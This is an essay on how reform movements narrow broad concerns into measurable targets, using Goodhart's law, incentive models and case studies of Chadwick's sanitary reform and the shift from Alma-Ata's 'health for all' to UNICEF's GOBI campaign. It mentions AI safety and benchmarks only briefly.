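# How reform movements narrow broad concerns into measurable targets, and whether AI safety is doing the same

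## Why movements turn broad concerns into numbers

Reform movements tend to begin with a systemic concern, which is a worry about how a whole system works, with many connected causes and harms. Examples include poverty, ecological decline and, more recently, the possible loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). Some years later, many of these movements spend most of their effort on something much smaller that people can count or test, such as a death rate, tons of carbon dioxide or a test score. Narrowing is the replacement of the broad concern with this smaller target. It happens in a movement's daily work, while its founding documents may still commit it to the whole concern. Historians, sociologists and economists have studied narrowing under several names, and they disagree about how much of it is a loss.

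The American Flood Control Act of 1936 is a small-scale example of turning a broad concern into a number. In it, Congress called destructive floods "a menace to national welfare" and barred any flood-control project unless the Army Corps of Engineers, the agency that built dams and levees, found a ratio of benefits to costs greater than one. The historian Theodore Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, points out that governments had expected public works to repay their cost since at least the seventeenth century, but loosely and without a fixed method.

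### Part, proxy and target

That change involved three decisions, which people arguing about measurement often treat as one. Planners narrowed the concern from everything floods do to a country to the gains and costs of a proposed dam or levee. They also chose a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands for something nobody can measure directly. Their proxy for a project's worth was the ratio of its gains to its costs in dollars. Congress then made the proxy a target, a value that people are asked, paid or required to reach.

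Any of these can happen without the others. A campaign against poverty may decide to work only on housing without counting anything. *What Numbers Do* gives the example of the American gay rights movement, where 10 per cent became the widely accepted estimate of the gay share of the population. That figure was a proxy for the group's presence, not a target.

The distinction matters most when something goes wrong, because each problem has a different remedy. If a movement has chosen the wrong part of a concern, measuring that part more accurately will not help. If it has chosen the right part but a poor proxy for it, better statistics may be enough. Sometimes both are sound, and the trouble starts only when money or punishment comes to depend on the figure. The remedy then is to change those incentives and keep the statistics as they are.

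### Distrust, money and doable problems

Expert bodies give up a good deal when they accept a formula. Porter's *Trust in Numbers* (1995) argues that they usually do so because outsiders distrust their discretion. Tacit knowledge and personal judgement work well enough in a small group whose members know one another. A large public cannot check a stranger's judgement, but it can check whether the stranger followed a rule. Porter therefore calls quantification a "technology of distance".

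The main case is the Corps of Engineers, which had long worked within a patronage system. Congressmen wanted projects for their districts and did not examine the figures closely. When budgets grew during the Depression, the Corps gained enemies. Electricity companies, which disliked competition from public dams, argued that it had ignored how power use varies over the day. Railroads, which competed with waterways, demanded to know how it forecast freight. These opponents rarely won, but they made it very hard for the agency to defend its discretion.

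A quarrel inside government did more damage. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the choice between them depended on the balance of irrigation and flood-control benefits. Each agency calculated benefits its own way, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the open fight went on for more than a decade. The wish to avoid another such fight led to uniform methods and the use of academic economists to apply them.

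American accountants also moved from judgement towards fixed rules. In the 1920s and 1930s, leading members of the profession argued that figures alone often mislead and that investors would do better to rely on an accountant's judgement, but they largely lost the argument. The profession set up its own standards board to keep the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, from dictating everything. Porter concludes that depending on calculation by rule is a sign of weakness, because elites are the people whom others allow to use discretion.

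These cases involve agencies and professions. They apply to reform movements only if a movement that asks a treasury or a parliament to act is in the same position as the Corps, facing people who have no reason to take its word. That position is common but not universal. A movement that faces distrust can still admit that its figures involve judgement. *In Numbers We Trust*, a review of Porter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, describes environmental risk assessment as a field with a vigorous public debate about its numbers, in which everyone knows that values and assumptions influence the calculations. The reviewer thinks the field is stronger for admitting this.

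Funders exert a different pressure because they have to choose among applicants and justify their choices, which gives them reason to prefer work whose results they can attribute to their money. Their preferences may also determine which part of a concern gets attention before anyone has proposed a number. Francis argues in *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) that, around 1930, the Garland Fund used the largest donation yet offered to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) to move it from a campaign against lynching and mob violence towards lawsuits over segregated schools. Francis attributes the shift to the fund's priorities and the NAACP's lack of money. The fund did call the NAACP "more effective per dollar spent", but gave this as a reason for choosing the organisation, not for choosing schools.

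Researchers have their own reasons to narrow a problem. In 1987 the sociologist Joan Fujimura wrote about "do-able" problems, meaning projects for which a scientist can bring together money, staff, equipment, materials and an interested audience, and produce a result. Her *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) applies the idea to cancer research. Cancer covers more than a hundred diseases, and before the mid-1970s immunologists, endocrinologists, geneticists and many others studied it at the level of cells and whole organisms. Molecular biologists then combined a theory, that certain normal genes can turn into cancer genes (oncogenes), with a standard set of laboratory techniques for manipulating DNA. Laboratories that adopted this package knew what to do next, with less trial and error.

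That was attractive because scientists needed publications to advance their careers and grants to produce them. A tumour virologist told Fujimura that funders wanted progress "within a political time span" and would not pay for a project that promised none within five years. The US National Institutes of Health listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that rise may be relabelling, since the agency created the category only in 1983. But its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because others had.

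The case shows that a field can come to define its subject by what its members are able to work on, without anyone deciding that the rest matters less. This doesn't make the oncogene theory wrong. New techniques let biologists test ideas about human cancer that nobody could have tested in 1970, and clinical and epidemiological research also continued. Distrust explains why a narrowed concern so often has to take the form of a public rule, but funders' preferences and the supply of doable problems have more to do with which part of the concern the rule covers.

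### Putting unlike things in one unit

To calculate a ratio of benefits to costs, the engineers first had to express different benefits, such as flood protection, irrigation and cheaper grain shipping, in dollars so that they could add them up. Sociologists call this commensuration. Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens, whose 1998 article established it as a subject of study, define it as the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. Carbon accounting, which expresses several gases as tonnes of carbon dioxide, is a modern example.

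Commensuration, or measuring different things in a common unit, turns differences of kind into differences of degree. People can then rank two things and trade one for the other, so that enough of the first makes up for losing the second. This helps anyone who has to divide a limited budget among several claims, but it also settles questions that only look technical. On the Kings River, the method for weighing irrigation against flood control would have decided which agency built the dam, and so whose purposes came first. Espeland and Stevens therefore treat commensuration as a form of power, and they see refusing it as political too. People who insist that a life or a homeland has no price object to the trade itself, so a better estimate of the price will not answer their objection.

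A common unit also leaves out whatever nobody has managed to convert into it. Leaving these things out has the same effect on the total as valuing them at zero, although no one has judged them to be worth zero. A later reader can't tell from the total that they are missing.

### What happens to a measure under pressure

The best-known warning about targets comes from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England. Economists had found stable relationships between the stock of money and quantities such as income and interest rates, and officials hoped to use them to guide policy. In the early 1970s the relationships broke down. Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Such a regularity reflects how banks and borrowers behave when they are pursuing their own ends.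 When the authorities try to control one kind of money, banks and borrowers shift their business into other kinds, and the old figure no longer carries the same information.

Most people now quote a later, broader version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published that sentence in a 1997 article on the auditing of British universities, and took the idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her wording is somewhat less cautious than Goodhart's because it omits his "tend to".

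Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who worked on how to evaluate social programmes, had independently reached a similar view. In a 1976 paper he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". His example was school test scores, which may be a good sign of what pupils know under normal teaching. When the scores become the goal of teaching, they lose that value and the teaching gets worse. People now have the same worry about AI benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing models.

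Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different kinds of damage, though they are often treated as one. Under Goodhart's law, a number no longer gives readers the information it once did. Campbell's law adds that the activity being measured is also harmed. Covid-19 testing illustrates both. In *Our touching faith in numbers*, Porter recalls that President Trump realised he could lower the recorded incidence of the disease by having fewer people tested. Fewer tests would have made the curve a worse guide to the epidemic and, by leaving more carriers unidentified, helped the disease to spread.

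Goal displacement is a related process in which an organisation comes to treat a means as its purpose, and it can happen without a faulty number. Robert Michels described it in 1911 in a study of European socialist parties, mainly the German one. Workers had built these parties to change society, but as the parties acquired funds, newspapers and salaried officials, their leaders grew wary of any action that might put the organisation at risk. Robert Merton gave the process its usual name in 1940, when he wrote that "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value" for bureaucrats who keep following rules that no longer serve anyone.

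An organisation can easily mistake a numerical target for its purpose. Managers hire staff to reach the target and use it to defend budgets, and after some years few people remain who joined for any other reason. This can happen even when nobody cheats and the figure is accurate. The target has displaced the original purpose if the organisation keeps pursuing it after somebody shows that meeting it no longer serves that purpose.

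### Numbers as a weapon of the weak

So far the numbers have mostly served regulators, managers and funders. Activists can use them too, as well as challenge them. This is the idea behind statactivism, a French current of thought whose name combines "statistics" and "activism". Isabelle Bruno, Emmanuel Didier and Julien Prévieux gathered its ideas in a 2014 book. Activists can expose the bias in an official indicator, build a rival one, or count what no official body has yet counted. French campaigners built a rival indicator called the BIP 40, an index of inequality and poverty whose name plays on the CAC 40 share index.

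The argument behind it is that injustice is easy to deny without a statistic. A published gap between men's and women's wages, for example, makes a public question of what would otherwise be one woman's grievance with her employer. The statistician and historian Alain Desrosières described statistics as a tool of weakness, which people with little power can use because the powerful have already agreed to be bound by figures. Porter's history gives this some support, since the rules that constrained the Corps allowed outsiders to challenge it publicly on its own terms.

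But the outsiders in that story were electricity companies and railroads, with experts on the payroll. Producing a number and defending it against hostile questions costs money, so weak groups are not equally able to do it. The statactivists' best examples are also mostly proxies that expose a condition, and the laws of Goodhart and Campbell apply once somebody uses a number for control. A poverty index that embarrasses a minister is at little risk of distortion at first. If it succeeds, the minister may adopt it as a target, and it then faces the same pressures as any other target. The two views therefore conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns numbers used to expose a problem and the other concerns numbers used as targets.

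### How a target both mobilises and diverts

Economists have a model for whether a target does more good than harm. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. Earlier economic models captured only the first effect, because they gave the worker a single task. When a worker has several tasks, incentive pay also shifts attention towards the ones the employer can measure.

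A small example in the spirit of that model shows the trade-off. Let *m* be the effort that a movement puts into the measured part of its concern and *u* the effort it puts into the unmeasured part, and let the value of its work be

value = 2√*m* + 2√*u*

Returns diminish because of the square roots. The first unit of effort on either part yields 2, and the second adds only 0.83. Outsiders see only the first term, 2√*m*.

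| Effort available | On *m* | On *u* | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units, split evenly | 4 | 4 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 8 units, all on the measured part | 8 | 0 | 5.66 | 5.66 |
| 4 units, split evenly | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 5.66 |

Suppose the movement already had eight units of effort and a target moves all of it to the measured part. The score rises from 4 to 5.66, a 41 per cent gain that anyone can verify, but total value falls from 8 to 5.66.

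Suppose that before the target the movement could raise only four units of effort, split evenly between the measured and unmeasured parts, for a value of 5.66. The target then attracts enough money and volunteers to double the effort to eight units, all of which go to the measured part. The measured score doubles, but the total value is still 5.66. If the target had more than doubled the effort, the total value would have risen even with the unmeasured part abandoned.

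Diverting some effort to the measured part does far less harm than diverting all of it. If a share *s* of all effort goes to the measured part, the movement breaks even when total effort grows by a factor of 2 / (1 + 2√(*s*(1 − *s*))). With nine tenths of the effort on the measured part, it needs 25 per cent more effort to make up the loss. With three quarters there, it needs only 7 per cent more. Most of the damage comes from losing the last of the unmeasured work, so a movement that protects even a modest amount of that work can tolerate a strong target.

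That reassurance depends on the formula adding the two kinds of work together, so that plenty of one can make up for none of the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat a case where it can't. A homeowner hires a builder and wants the job done quickly, which is easy to measure, but also wants careful work and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. If the builder takes no care at all, the job is worthless however quickly it is finished. The model assumes that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and, on a fixed fee, will divide it as the client prefers. Any bonus for speed then leads the builder to put all his effort into speed, which makes the job worthless. The homeowner does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus, even if speed can be measured well.

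In other cases the diversion never happens, because the two kinds of work help each other. In the model the right reward for measured work rises and falls with

*B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

Here *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of doing a little more measured work and a little more unmeasured work, and *C*₂₂ is the rate at which unmeasured work becomes more burdensome as people do more of it. The most important term is *C*₁₂, the effect of doing one kind of work on the burden of doing a little more of the other. If the two kinds of work compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and the reward should be weaker. If teaching pupils to read makes it easier to teach them to think, *C*₁₂ is negative and a reward for reading scores brings more of both kinds of teaching.

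The model also suggests a remedy that keeps the target, which is to give the measurable tasks to one person, with strong incentives, and the rest to another on a fixed wage. A movement could do the same by dividing the work among organisations, provided that someone funds those without measurable results.

The evidence that Holmstrom and Milgrom cite comes from firms. American electronics companies, for example, tended to use salaried sales staff instead of independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. In one respect, targets suit movements better than firms. A firm can pay for more hours, while a movement often has very little effort to divert until a clear goal attracts it. Whether a target helps a movement therefore depends on how much effort it attracts and how much it diverts from other work.

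### Four questions for each case

The square roots are an invention, and no historical movement left a record of *u*. What a historian can do is look for the same quantities in rougher form, by asking of each movement:

- What was the concern? The answer has to come from what the founders wrote before the number existed, since later accounts tend to describe the concern in the number's terms.
- What became the number? This covers who chose the part, the proxy and the target, and under which pressure.
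- What was gained? Gains include the effort, money and law that the number attracted, and any improvement in people's lives that would probably not have come without it.
- What was lost? A harm that left the agenda counts as a loss only if somebody was working on it before, or plausibly would have been.

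## How British sanitary reform turned poverty into drains and death rates, 1837 to 1875

In the 1830s many British doctors believed that poverty made people ill. Those who treated paupers at public expense saw patients whose wages bought too little food and whose work wore them out. They also blamed filthy streets and foul water, but as one cause among several. By 1848, when Parliament passed the first Public Health Act, official attention had moved to drainage, water supply and refuse. Christopher Hamlin's *Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick* (1998) is the main history of that change.

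William Pulteney Alison, professor of medicine at Edinburgh, was the leading spokesman for the older view. In an 1840 book on poor relief in Scotland, he argued that poverty made epidemics more likely, faster and more severe, though it did not cause them by itself. According to the blog Cost of Living, he attributed this to "deficient nourishment" and "mental depression".

Alison's argument was awkward for the government in London because the New Poor Law of 1834 had restricted relief for people living in their own homes and offered them the workhouse instead. If he was right, the law was helping to spread fever. Edwin Chadwick, one of the law's chief architects, was secretary to the Poor Law Commission, which ran the system.

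### Sixty-three deaths from starvation

England and Wales began civil registration of deaths in 1837. William Farr, who had trained in medicine, compiled the figures at the General Register Office. Chadwick had lobbied for his appointment. In an 1839 report, Farr listed 63 deaths from starvation in half a year. He added that hunger killed far more people than the registers showed, because it usually worked indirectly, "in the production of diseases of various kinds".

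Chadwick complained to the Registrar General that such remarks would lead people to think the relief system inadequate or badly run. Mangham (2015), in *Starving by Numbers*, follows the quarrel through their letters. The Poor Law commissioners found that at least 36 of the 63 cases were infants who had died during weaning. Some of the adults had refused to enter a workhouse. One of the commissioners' examples was Ester Beaumont of Sheffield, aged 57, who had lost her relief at home under the new law and been offered a workhouse place instead. Mangham finds it extraordinary that they thought her case supported their argument.

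Farr conceded only that he had wrongly attributed all the deaths to coroners' inquests. He maintained that "it was still starvation" whether the dead were infants or old people, and whether or not anyone had been negligent.

Farr wanted to record what had killed each person, while Chadwick wanted to know whether the Poor Law was to blame. Chadwick did not count a death as evidence against the law if the pauper had refused the workhouse. They disagreed about what counts as a cause of death, so recounting the 63 cases could not have settled the dispute.

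Farr's remark about indirect effects mattered more than the 63 deaths. If a hungry labourer died of typhus, the registrar recorded typhus as the cause. Hunger could appear in the statistics only when it killed without disease, which was rare, while every fatal fever added to a total that sanitary reformers could use. Chadwick's 1842 report opened with such a total. *General Report on the Sanatory Condition of the Labouring Population*, a contemporary review, quotes his figure of 56,461 deaths from epidemic and contagious diseases in England and Wales in 1838. Chadwick compared this to emptying the county of Westmorland every year, and called most of the deaths preventable.

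### From destitution to filth

Chadwick had concluded that filth caused fever before he had much evidence for it. Poor Law Commission reports published in 1838 and 1839 traced fever in London to filthy surroundings, relying mostly on selected medical testimony. In 1839 he began a national inquiry on the same premise. When he extended it to Scotland in 1840, Alison and several colleagues objected that destitution mattered more than filth. Chadwick asked an ally, the physician Neil Arnott, to write a rebuttal.

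*Edwin Chadwick and the Poverty of Statistics* (Hanley, 2002) shows that in August 1840, about a week before Arnott's rebuttal arrived, Chadwick also asked the General Register Office how long people of different classes lived. The office did not record class, so he turned to doctors, clergymen and Poor Law clerks around the country, offered some of them expenses, and collected data on more than 25,000 deaths. He sorted the dead into gentry and professional men, tradesmen and farmers, and labourers, and calculated the average age at death in each group.

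Labourers in Manchester died at 17 on average, and gentry in rural Rutland at 52. Chadwick's argument relied on comparing the poor of the two places. Rutland's farm labourers earned at most half as much as Manchester's factory workers, but their average age at death was about twice as high, and the same as that of Manchester's gentry. Chadwick reasoned that if poverty were the main cause of early death, the worse-paid labourers should have died younger. He concluded that place mattered more than income, and that Manchester's dirt was causing the early deaths.

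Chadwick put this chapter straight after his evidence that poverty was not the chief cause of disease. He also reversed the causal argument, having written in 1833 that sickness often drove labourers into destitution. On that view, a town that built sewers would have fewer paupers to support, and the Poor Law could stay as it was.

Hamlin thinks this was the purpose. In *Edwin Chadwick Revisited*, an essay review of Hamlin's book, Hardy summarises his argument as being that Chadwick took up sanitation out of expediency, because it kept doctors and politicians from dwelling on the failings of the New Poor Law or the illness poverty caused, and because his own career was at risk. Hamlin describes the report as having "the barest pretence of a general induction". Chadwick selected suggestive cases and suppressed views he did not share. Governments that feared revolution also had reason to welcome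 a remedy that left wages and relief unchanged.

Hanley accepts much of this but thinks Hamlin goes too far. In *Review of Public Health and Social Justice in the Age of Chadwick* (2000), Hanley objected to Hamlin's description of the sanitary programme as politically "innocuous". In the 2002 article, Hanley argues that comparing place with class was a real test, and a better one than Chadwick had tried before. Alison's own best test was no stronger. He had observed that destitute people on the top floors of Edinburgh tenements caught fever more often than better-off people below them, who breathed fouler air.

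Medical statisticians did not support Alison either. Farr himself wrote in 1837 that the available data "annihilate the supposition" that want of food explained the higher mortality of cities. In 1842 a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that included both Alison and Chadwick reported that it could not trace the effects of destitution on disease and death in Scottish towns.

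Chadwick had a political motive and a defensible hypothesis, but his statistic, the average age at death, was weak. A fast-growing town like Manchester has many young families and few old people, so most of the people who die there are young, and the average is low even if the town is healthy. Chadwick knew that infant deaths lowered his averages, but he welcomed this because he thought infants suffered most from dirt. His figures show that Manchester differed from Rutland, but not how much of the difference was due to filth.

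### A death rate of 23 per 1,000

The Public Health Act 1848 set up a General Board of Health in London, with Chadwick as its driving force, and let it send inspectors to towns on two grounds. Under section 8, as printed in the Irish Statute Book's *Public Health Act 1848*, one tenth of the ratepayers could petition for an inspector, provided they numbered at least thirty. The Board could also send one without a petition if a place had averaged more than 23 deaths a year per 1,000 inhabitants over at least seven years.

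In *The Public Health Act of 1848*, Fee and Brown describe 23 per 1,000 as the national crude death rate and write that the Board could impose a local board of health where the rate was higher. Section 8 of the Act only let the Board order an inquiry "if and when they shall think fit", and then decide whether to go further. But a fixed figure was still useful to a central body that many towns distrusted, as Porter's history of the Corps of Engineers would suggest.

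The crude death rate is simple to compute:

crude death rate = 1,000 × deaths in a year / population

The crude death rate can change when a town's mix of ages changes, even if nobody's health does. It is an average of the death rates at each age, weighted by the number of people that age in the town, and those rates differ greatly. In the invented example below, a mill town and a market town each have 10,000 people, and people of the same age face the same risk of dying in both.

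| Age | Deaths per 1,000, both towns | Mill town: people | Mill town: deaths | Market town: people | Market town: deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 70 | 1,200 | 84 | 1,300 | 91 |
| 5 to 59 | 10 | 8,400 | 84 | 7,700 | 77 |
| 60 and over | 70 | 400 | 28 | 1,000 | 70 |
| All ages | | 10,000 | 196 | 10,000 | 238 |

The mill town, which has drawn in young workers, has a crude death rate of 19.6. The market town has a rate of 23.8 and qualifies for an inspector. If the risk of dying in the mill town rose by 15 per cent at every age, its crude rate would rise to 22.5, which is still under the limit. The Board could then act against the market town but not the mill town, even though the mill town would be less healthy.

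Statisticians knew of the problem and a solution before the Act passed. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (Keiding and Clayton, 2014) traces the solution to a meeting of the Statistical Society of London in January 1844. Chadwick had told the society the previous December that the crude death rate was a poor guide to length of life in a population that was not stationary, and had recommended his average age at death instead. Francis Neison, an actuary, answered a few weeks later by pointing out that neither measure could fairly compare districts, because no two have the same mix of ages. He proposed taking the death rate at each age in a district and applying it to one standard population. If the market town in the example is the standard, its own rate stays at 23.8 and the less healthy mill town's becomes 27.4, which puts the two towns in the right order.

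Parliament nevertheless wrote the crude rate into law. Some local officials adjusted their figures. The *Report of the Medical Officer of Health for St. Giles District* of 1858, for example, allowed for differing proportions of children when it compared parts of that London parish. According to Keiding and Clayton, the Registrar General's reports began using standardised rates routinely only in 1883.

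The crude death rate did less harm than it might have, because the Board seldom used it to impose the Act. Most places that came under the Act had asked to. *Local Politics and Public Health in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Plymouth* reports that by early 1854 the General Board could name only 284 towns that had formally applied, and that 182 had completed the legal process by December 1853. Many applicants were either fairly healthy already or too small to afford the works.

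The threshold of 23 deaths per 1,000 people counted deaths from every cause, including hunger and overwork. The concern narrowed at the next step, when the Act directed the inspector to examine sewerage, drainage, water supply and burial grounds, but did not mention wages or food. A town that exceeded the threshold because its people were dying of poverty could therefore receive advice about its drains.

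### What the drains achieved

Chadwick's plan narrowed further as he tried to carry it out. By the later 1840s he wanted every town to build one integrated system, with a constant water supply, drains from each house, pipe sewers, and sewage sold as fertiliser. He told local authorities that had been making improvements in their own way that they had wasted ratepayers' money. Engineers disagreed with him about the design of sewers. Hansard for March 1853 records complaints about the Board from Portsmouth, Worcester, Salford and Brighton, among other towns. Chadwick lost his post in 1854, but his idea of public health lasted, and the Public Health Act 1875 consolidated the sanitary law that had developed since.

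The death rate in England and Wales fell by about 30 per cent between the 1850s and the first decade of the twentieth century. Scholars disagree about how much water and sewers contributed to this. *Edwin Chadwick*, a recent biographical article, credits the fall after 1875 largely to the campaign for stronger legislation that Chadwick, Farr and Florence Nightingale waged between 1858 and 1871. Fogel (1989), in *Second Thoughts on the European Escape from Hunger*, estimates that better nutrition explains nearly all of the decline in mortality in England, France and Sweden between 1775 and 1875, and about half of the decline after that.

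If Fogel is right, Alison had a stronger case than Chadwick about the period in which they were arguing, and sanitation could have become a major cause of falling death rates only later, when many more towns had built the works. Fogel's estimate covers three countries and does not isolate the effect of any British law. Farr's "healthy districts" were places with death rates of 17 per 1,000 or less, where industry had mostly neither grown nor declined. Their death rate also fell by about 30 per cent over the same half-century, which is hard to explain if urban sewers caused most of the fall in the national death rate. The comparison is rough, because more and more people were moving into large towns, and this alone would have raised the national rate. Improvements inside the towns may therefore have been greater than the national figure suggests.

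### What left the agenda

Wages, food and working hours dropped out of public health, though not all of them dropped out of politics. Factory law came to cover hours and child labour. *The Life and Doctrine of Sir Edwin Chadwick* recounts how Chadwick had helped to start this by serving on the factory commission of 1833, whose work led to government inspectors and a half-time system for children. But the claim that a doctor could prescribe higher wages or more relief against fever disappeared. Hardy sees the result in the way people still sort these subjects, with drains and water under "public health" and sickness benefits and infant welfare under other names. She adds that Chadwick and his investigators were mainly interested in the health of working men. They treated women, children and the old as the men's responsibility, although these groups also gained from cleaner water.

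A death rate was also a poor guide to illnesses that did not kill. Chadwick reasoned that each death from fever stood for many more people who had fallen sick and recovered. This was sound for fever but not for rickets, a bone disease that deforms children. John Snow, the physician famous for tracing cholera to water, wrote about a suspected cause in *On the adulteration of bread as a cause of rickets*. A commentary published with the paper's 2003 reprint calls rickets one of the most important "hidden diseases" of the nineteenth century. Rickets did not appear among the certified causes of death, and public health officials paid it little attention.

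Chadwick's defenders usually argue, with good reason, that the wider programme had no chance of passing. Ratepayers objected even to paying for sewers, and no government was likely to accept a report that blamed its own Poor Law for epidemics. A narrow plan that Parliament would pass may have saved more lives than a broad one it would have rejected. In the late 1970s, advocates of selective primary health care made a similar case for poor countries.

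But the defence is overstated, because Parliament passed several parts of the wider programme in the same decade. It reformed the Scottish poor law in 1845, after Alison's campaign. In 1846 it repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept bread expensive, and in 1847 it limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours' work a day. A single public health law covering wages, food and hours was probably out of reach, but Chadwick could still have asked for sewers without arguing, against Alison, that destitution was a minor cause of disease.

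## How global health and development moved from "health for all" to countable interventions, 1978 to 2015

By the 1970s, William Alison's old argument that doctors could not deal with disease while ignoring poverty had powerful supporters at the World Health Organization (WHO). Since the 1950s, WHO had put much of its effort into campaigns against single diseases, and the largest, to eradicate malaria, had failed. In 1975, a joint report by WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, described the main diseases of poor countries as "the results of poverty, squalor and ignorance". Cueto (2004) links this change in thinking to new leaders at WHO. Halfdan Mahler, a Danish tuberculosis specialist, became director-general in 1973, and Kenneth Newell ran the division responsible for health services.

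In September 1978 the two agencies held a conference at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan. The Soviet Union offered $2 million towards it. According to *Kenneth Newell* (Litsios, 2021), Soviet officials feared that China's "barefoot doctors", or village health workers, would become the world's model. Delegates from 134 governments approved a declaration by acclamation, along with the slogan "Health for All by the Year 2000".

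### What the declaration asked for

The *Alma-Ata Declaration* defined health as complete physical, mental and social well-being, and named primary health care as the way to achieve this. It defined primary health care broadly, to include health education, food supply and nutrition, safe water and sanitation, care of mothers and children, family planning, immunisation, control of local diseases, treatment of common illnesses and injuries, and essential drugs.

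Communities were to help plan and run all this. *Health for all beyond 2000* (Hall and Taylor, 2003) describes a scheme in which village committees would oversee services and village health workers would fill the gaps where there were no doctors or nurses. Newell thought community involvement was central. He contrasted a programme that gives food to a malnourished child with a village that has become able to feed its own children.

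The declaration also tied health to the New International Economic Order, a programme for a fairer world economy that the UN General Assembly had adopted in 1974 at the urging of poor countries. It suggested that disarmament could free up money for the health plan. Nobody at Alma-Ata had estimated the plan's cost or said which part should come first.

### Ranking diseases by what could be done about them

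In 1979, Julia Walsh, a Harvard physician, and Kenneth Warren, of the Rockefeller Foundation, called the goal set at Alma-Ata the year before "above reproach" but unattainable, because it needed too much money and too many trained staff. They proposed starting with the few diseases that did the most harm and that health workers could already prevent or treat cheaply (*Selective Primary Health Care*, reprinted as Walsh and Warren, 1980).

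They rated each infection on how common it was, how much illness it caused, how often it killed and how feasible it was to control. Lassa fever, for example, killed between 30 and 66 per cent of patients in the few known outbreaks, but nobody knew how it spread and there was no vaccine, so a campaign against it would have achieved little. Roundworm infected about a billion people but rarely killed them, and they soon caught it again after treatment. Malaria killed only about one in a thousand of those infected, but it infected more than 300 million people a year, killed about a million children a year in Africa alone, and responded to drugs and spraying. It therefore went into the top group, with diarrhoeal diseases, measles, whooping cough, neonatal tetanus and schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms.

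Walsh and Warren gave great weight to whether a disease could feasibly be controlled. Respiratory infections were common and often fatal, but they placed them in the middle group because they saw no effective way to control them. They put malnutrition there too because its control was "complex", although one investigation in Latin America had found it to be an associated cause of half of child deaths. William Farr had met the same difficulty in the 1830s, when hunger killed mostly through other diseases. Walsh and Warren suspected that children's nutrition would improve once their infections were under control.

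They then estimated costs for a model district in rural Africa with 500,000 people. Mobile teams would visit every four to six months. They would vaccinate children against measles, diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, vaccinate pregnant women against tetanus, encourage breastfeeding, and hand out malaria drugs and packets of rehydration salts. The table compares this plan with some of the alternatives they considered.

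| Approach | Cost per head (US$) | Cost per infant or child death averted (US$) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic health care by village workers | 0.40 to 7.50 | 144 to 20,000 (median 700) |
| Mosquito control for malaria | 2.00 | 600 (infants only) |
| Community water and sanitation | 30 to 54 | 3,600 to 4,300 |
| Selective primary health care | 0.25 | 200 to 250 |

At 25 cents a head, the selective plan would cost $125,000 a year in the model district and prevent between 500 and 625 deaths. That was attractive to donors, but the figures were weaker than the table suggests. Walsh and Warren acknowledged that nobody had tried such a programme. Their estimate combined results from separate studies with the cost of a mobile service in Botswana, and assumed that the teams would reach half of the children and mothers. The figures for basic health care came from real projects of very different kinds. The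 one with the most careful accounts, at Narangwal in India, had averted infant deaths through medical care for $144 each, less than the selective plan was expected to cost per death prevented.

The comparison also counted only deaths. Walsh and Warren acknowledged this and explained that other benefits were much harder to quantify. For example, a nearby water supply could save women hours of carrying and irrigate a garden. The last column left out these benefits, and water came out as the worst value for money. A planner who cared about women's time as well as children's deaths might have ranked the options differently using the same evidence.

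They called the plan "an interim strategy" in their subtitle, and in their conclusion they recommended it only until comprehensive care could reach everyone. They also wanted each area to add or drop treatments to suit its own diseases.

### From Bellagio to four letters

The selective approach gained influential backers in 1979 at a small conference held by the Rockefeller Foundation at its centre in Bellagio, Italy. The participants included Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, and the head of USAID, the American aid agency. Mahler also attended, after some hesitation, and never openly confronted the new approach.

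James Grant, who became head of UNICEF in 1980, made selective primary health care a worldwide campaign. He believed that agencies with limited money and brief political openings had to turn general aims into specific actions with deadlines. *The evolution of selective primary health care* (Warren, 1988) describes UNICEF's launch of a "Children's Revolution" in 1982 and 1983 as the breakthrough. The campaign promoted growth monitoring, oral rehydration, breastfeeding and immunisation, together known as GOBI.

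GOBI was narrower than the plan it came from, dropping malaria drugs and the idea that each district would choose its own priorities. It still left out pneumonia because treatment was thought to require antibiotics, which health workers without medical qualifications could not legally give in many countries. Cueto notes that the four measures had clear targets and appeared easy to monitor, and that agencies could raise money for them more easily because they could report success sooner. Some agencies later added food supplements, female literacy and family planning, restoring a little of what Alma-Ata had included.

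### Why immunisation did best

The four measures did not do equally well. Growth monitoring required mothers to keep weight charts, but many could not read, and the scales were often faulty. Breastfeeding campaigns faced opposition from infant formula makers, whose worldwide sales were about $2 billion a year, and donors had little enthusiasm for fighting them. USAID strongly supported oral rehydration, a drink of salts and sugar that replaces the fluid lost in diarrhoea, and production of the packets rose dramatically in the early 1980s. But production figures do not show whether parents used the packets correctly, and children who recovered often went back to drinking the same unsafe water.

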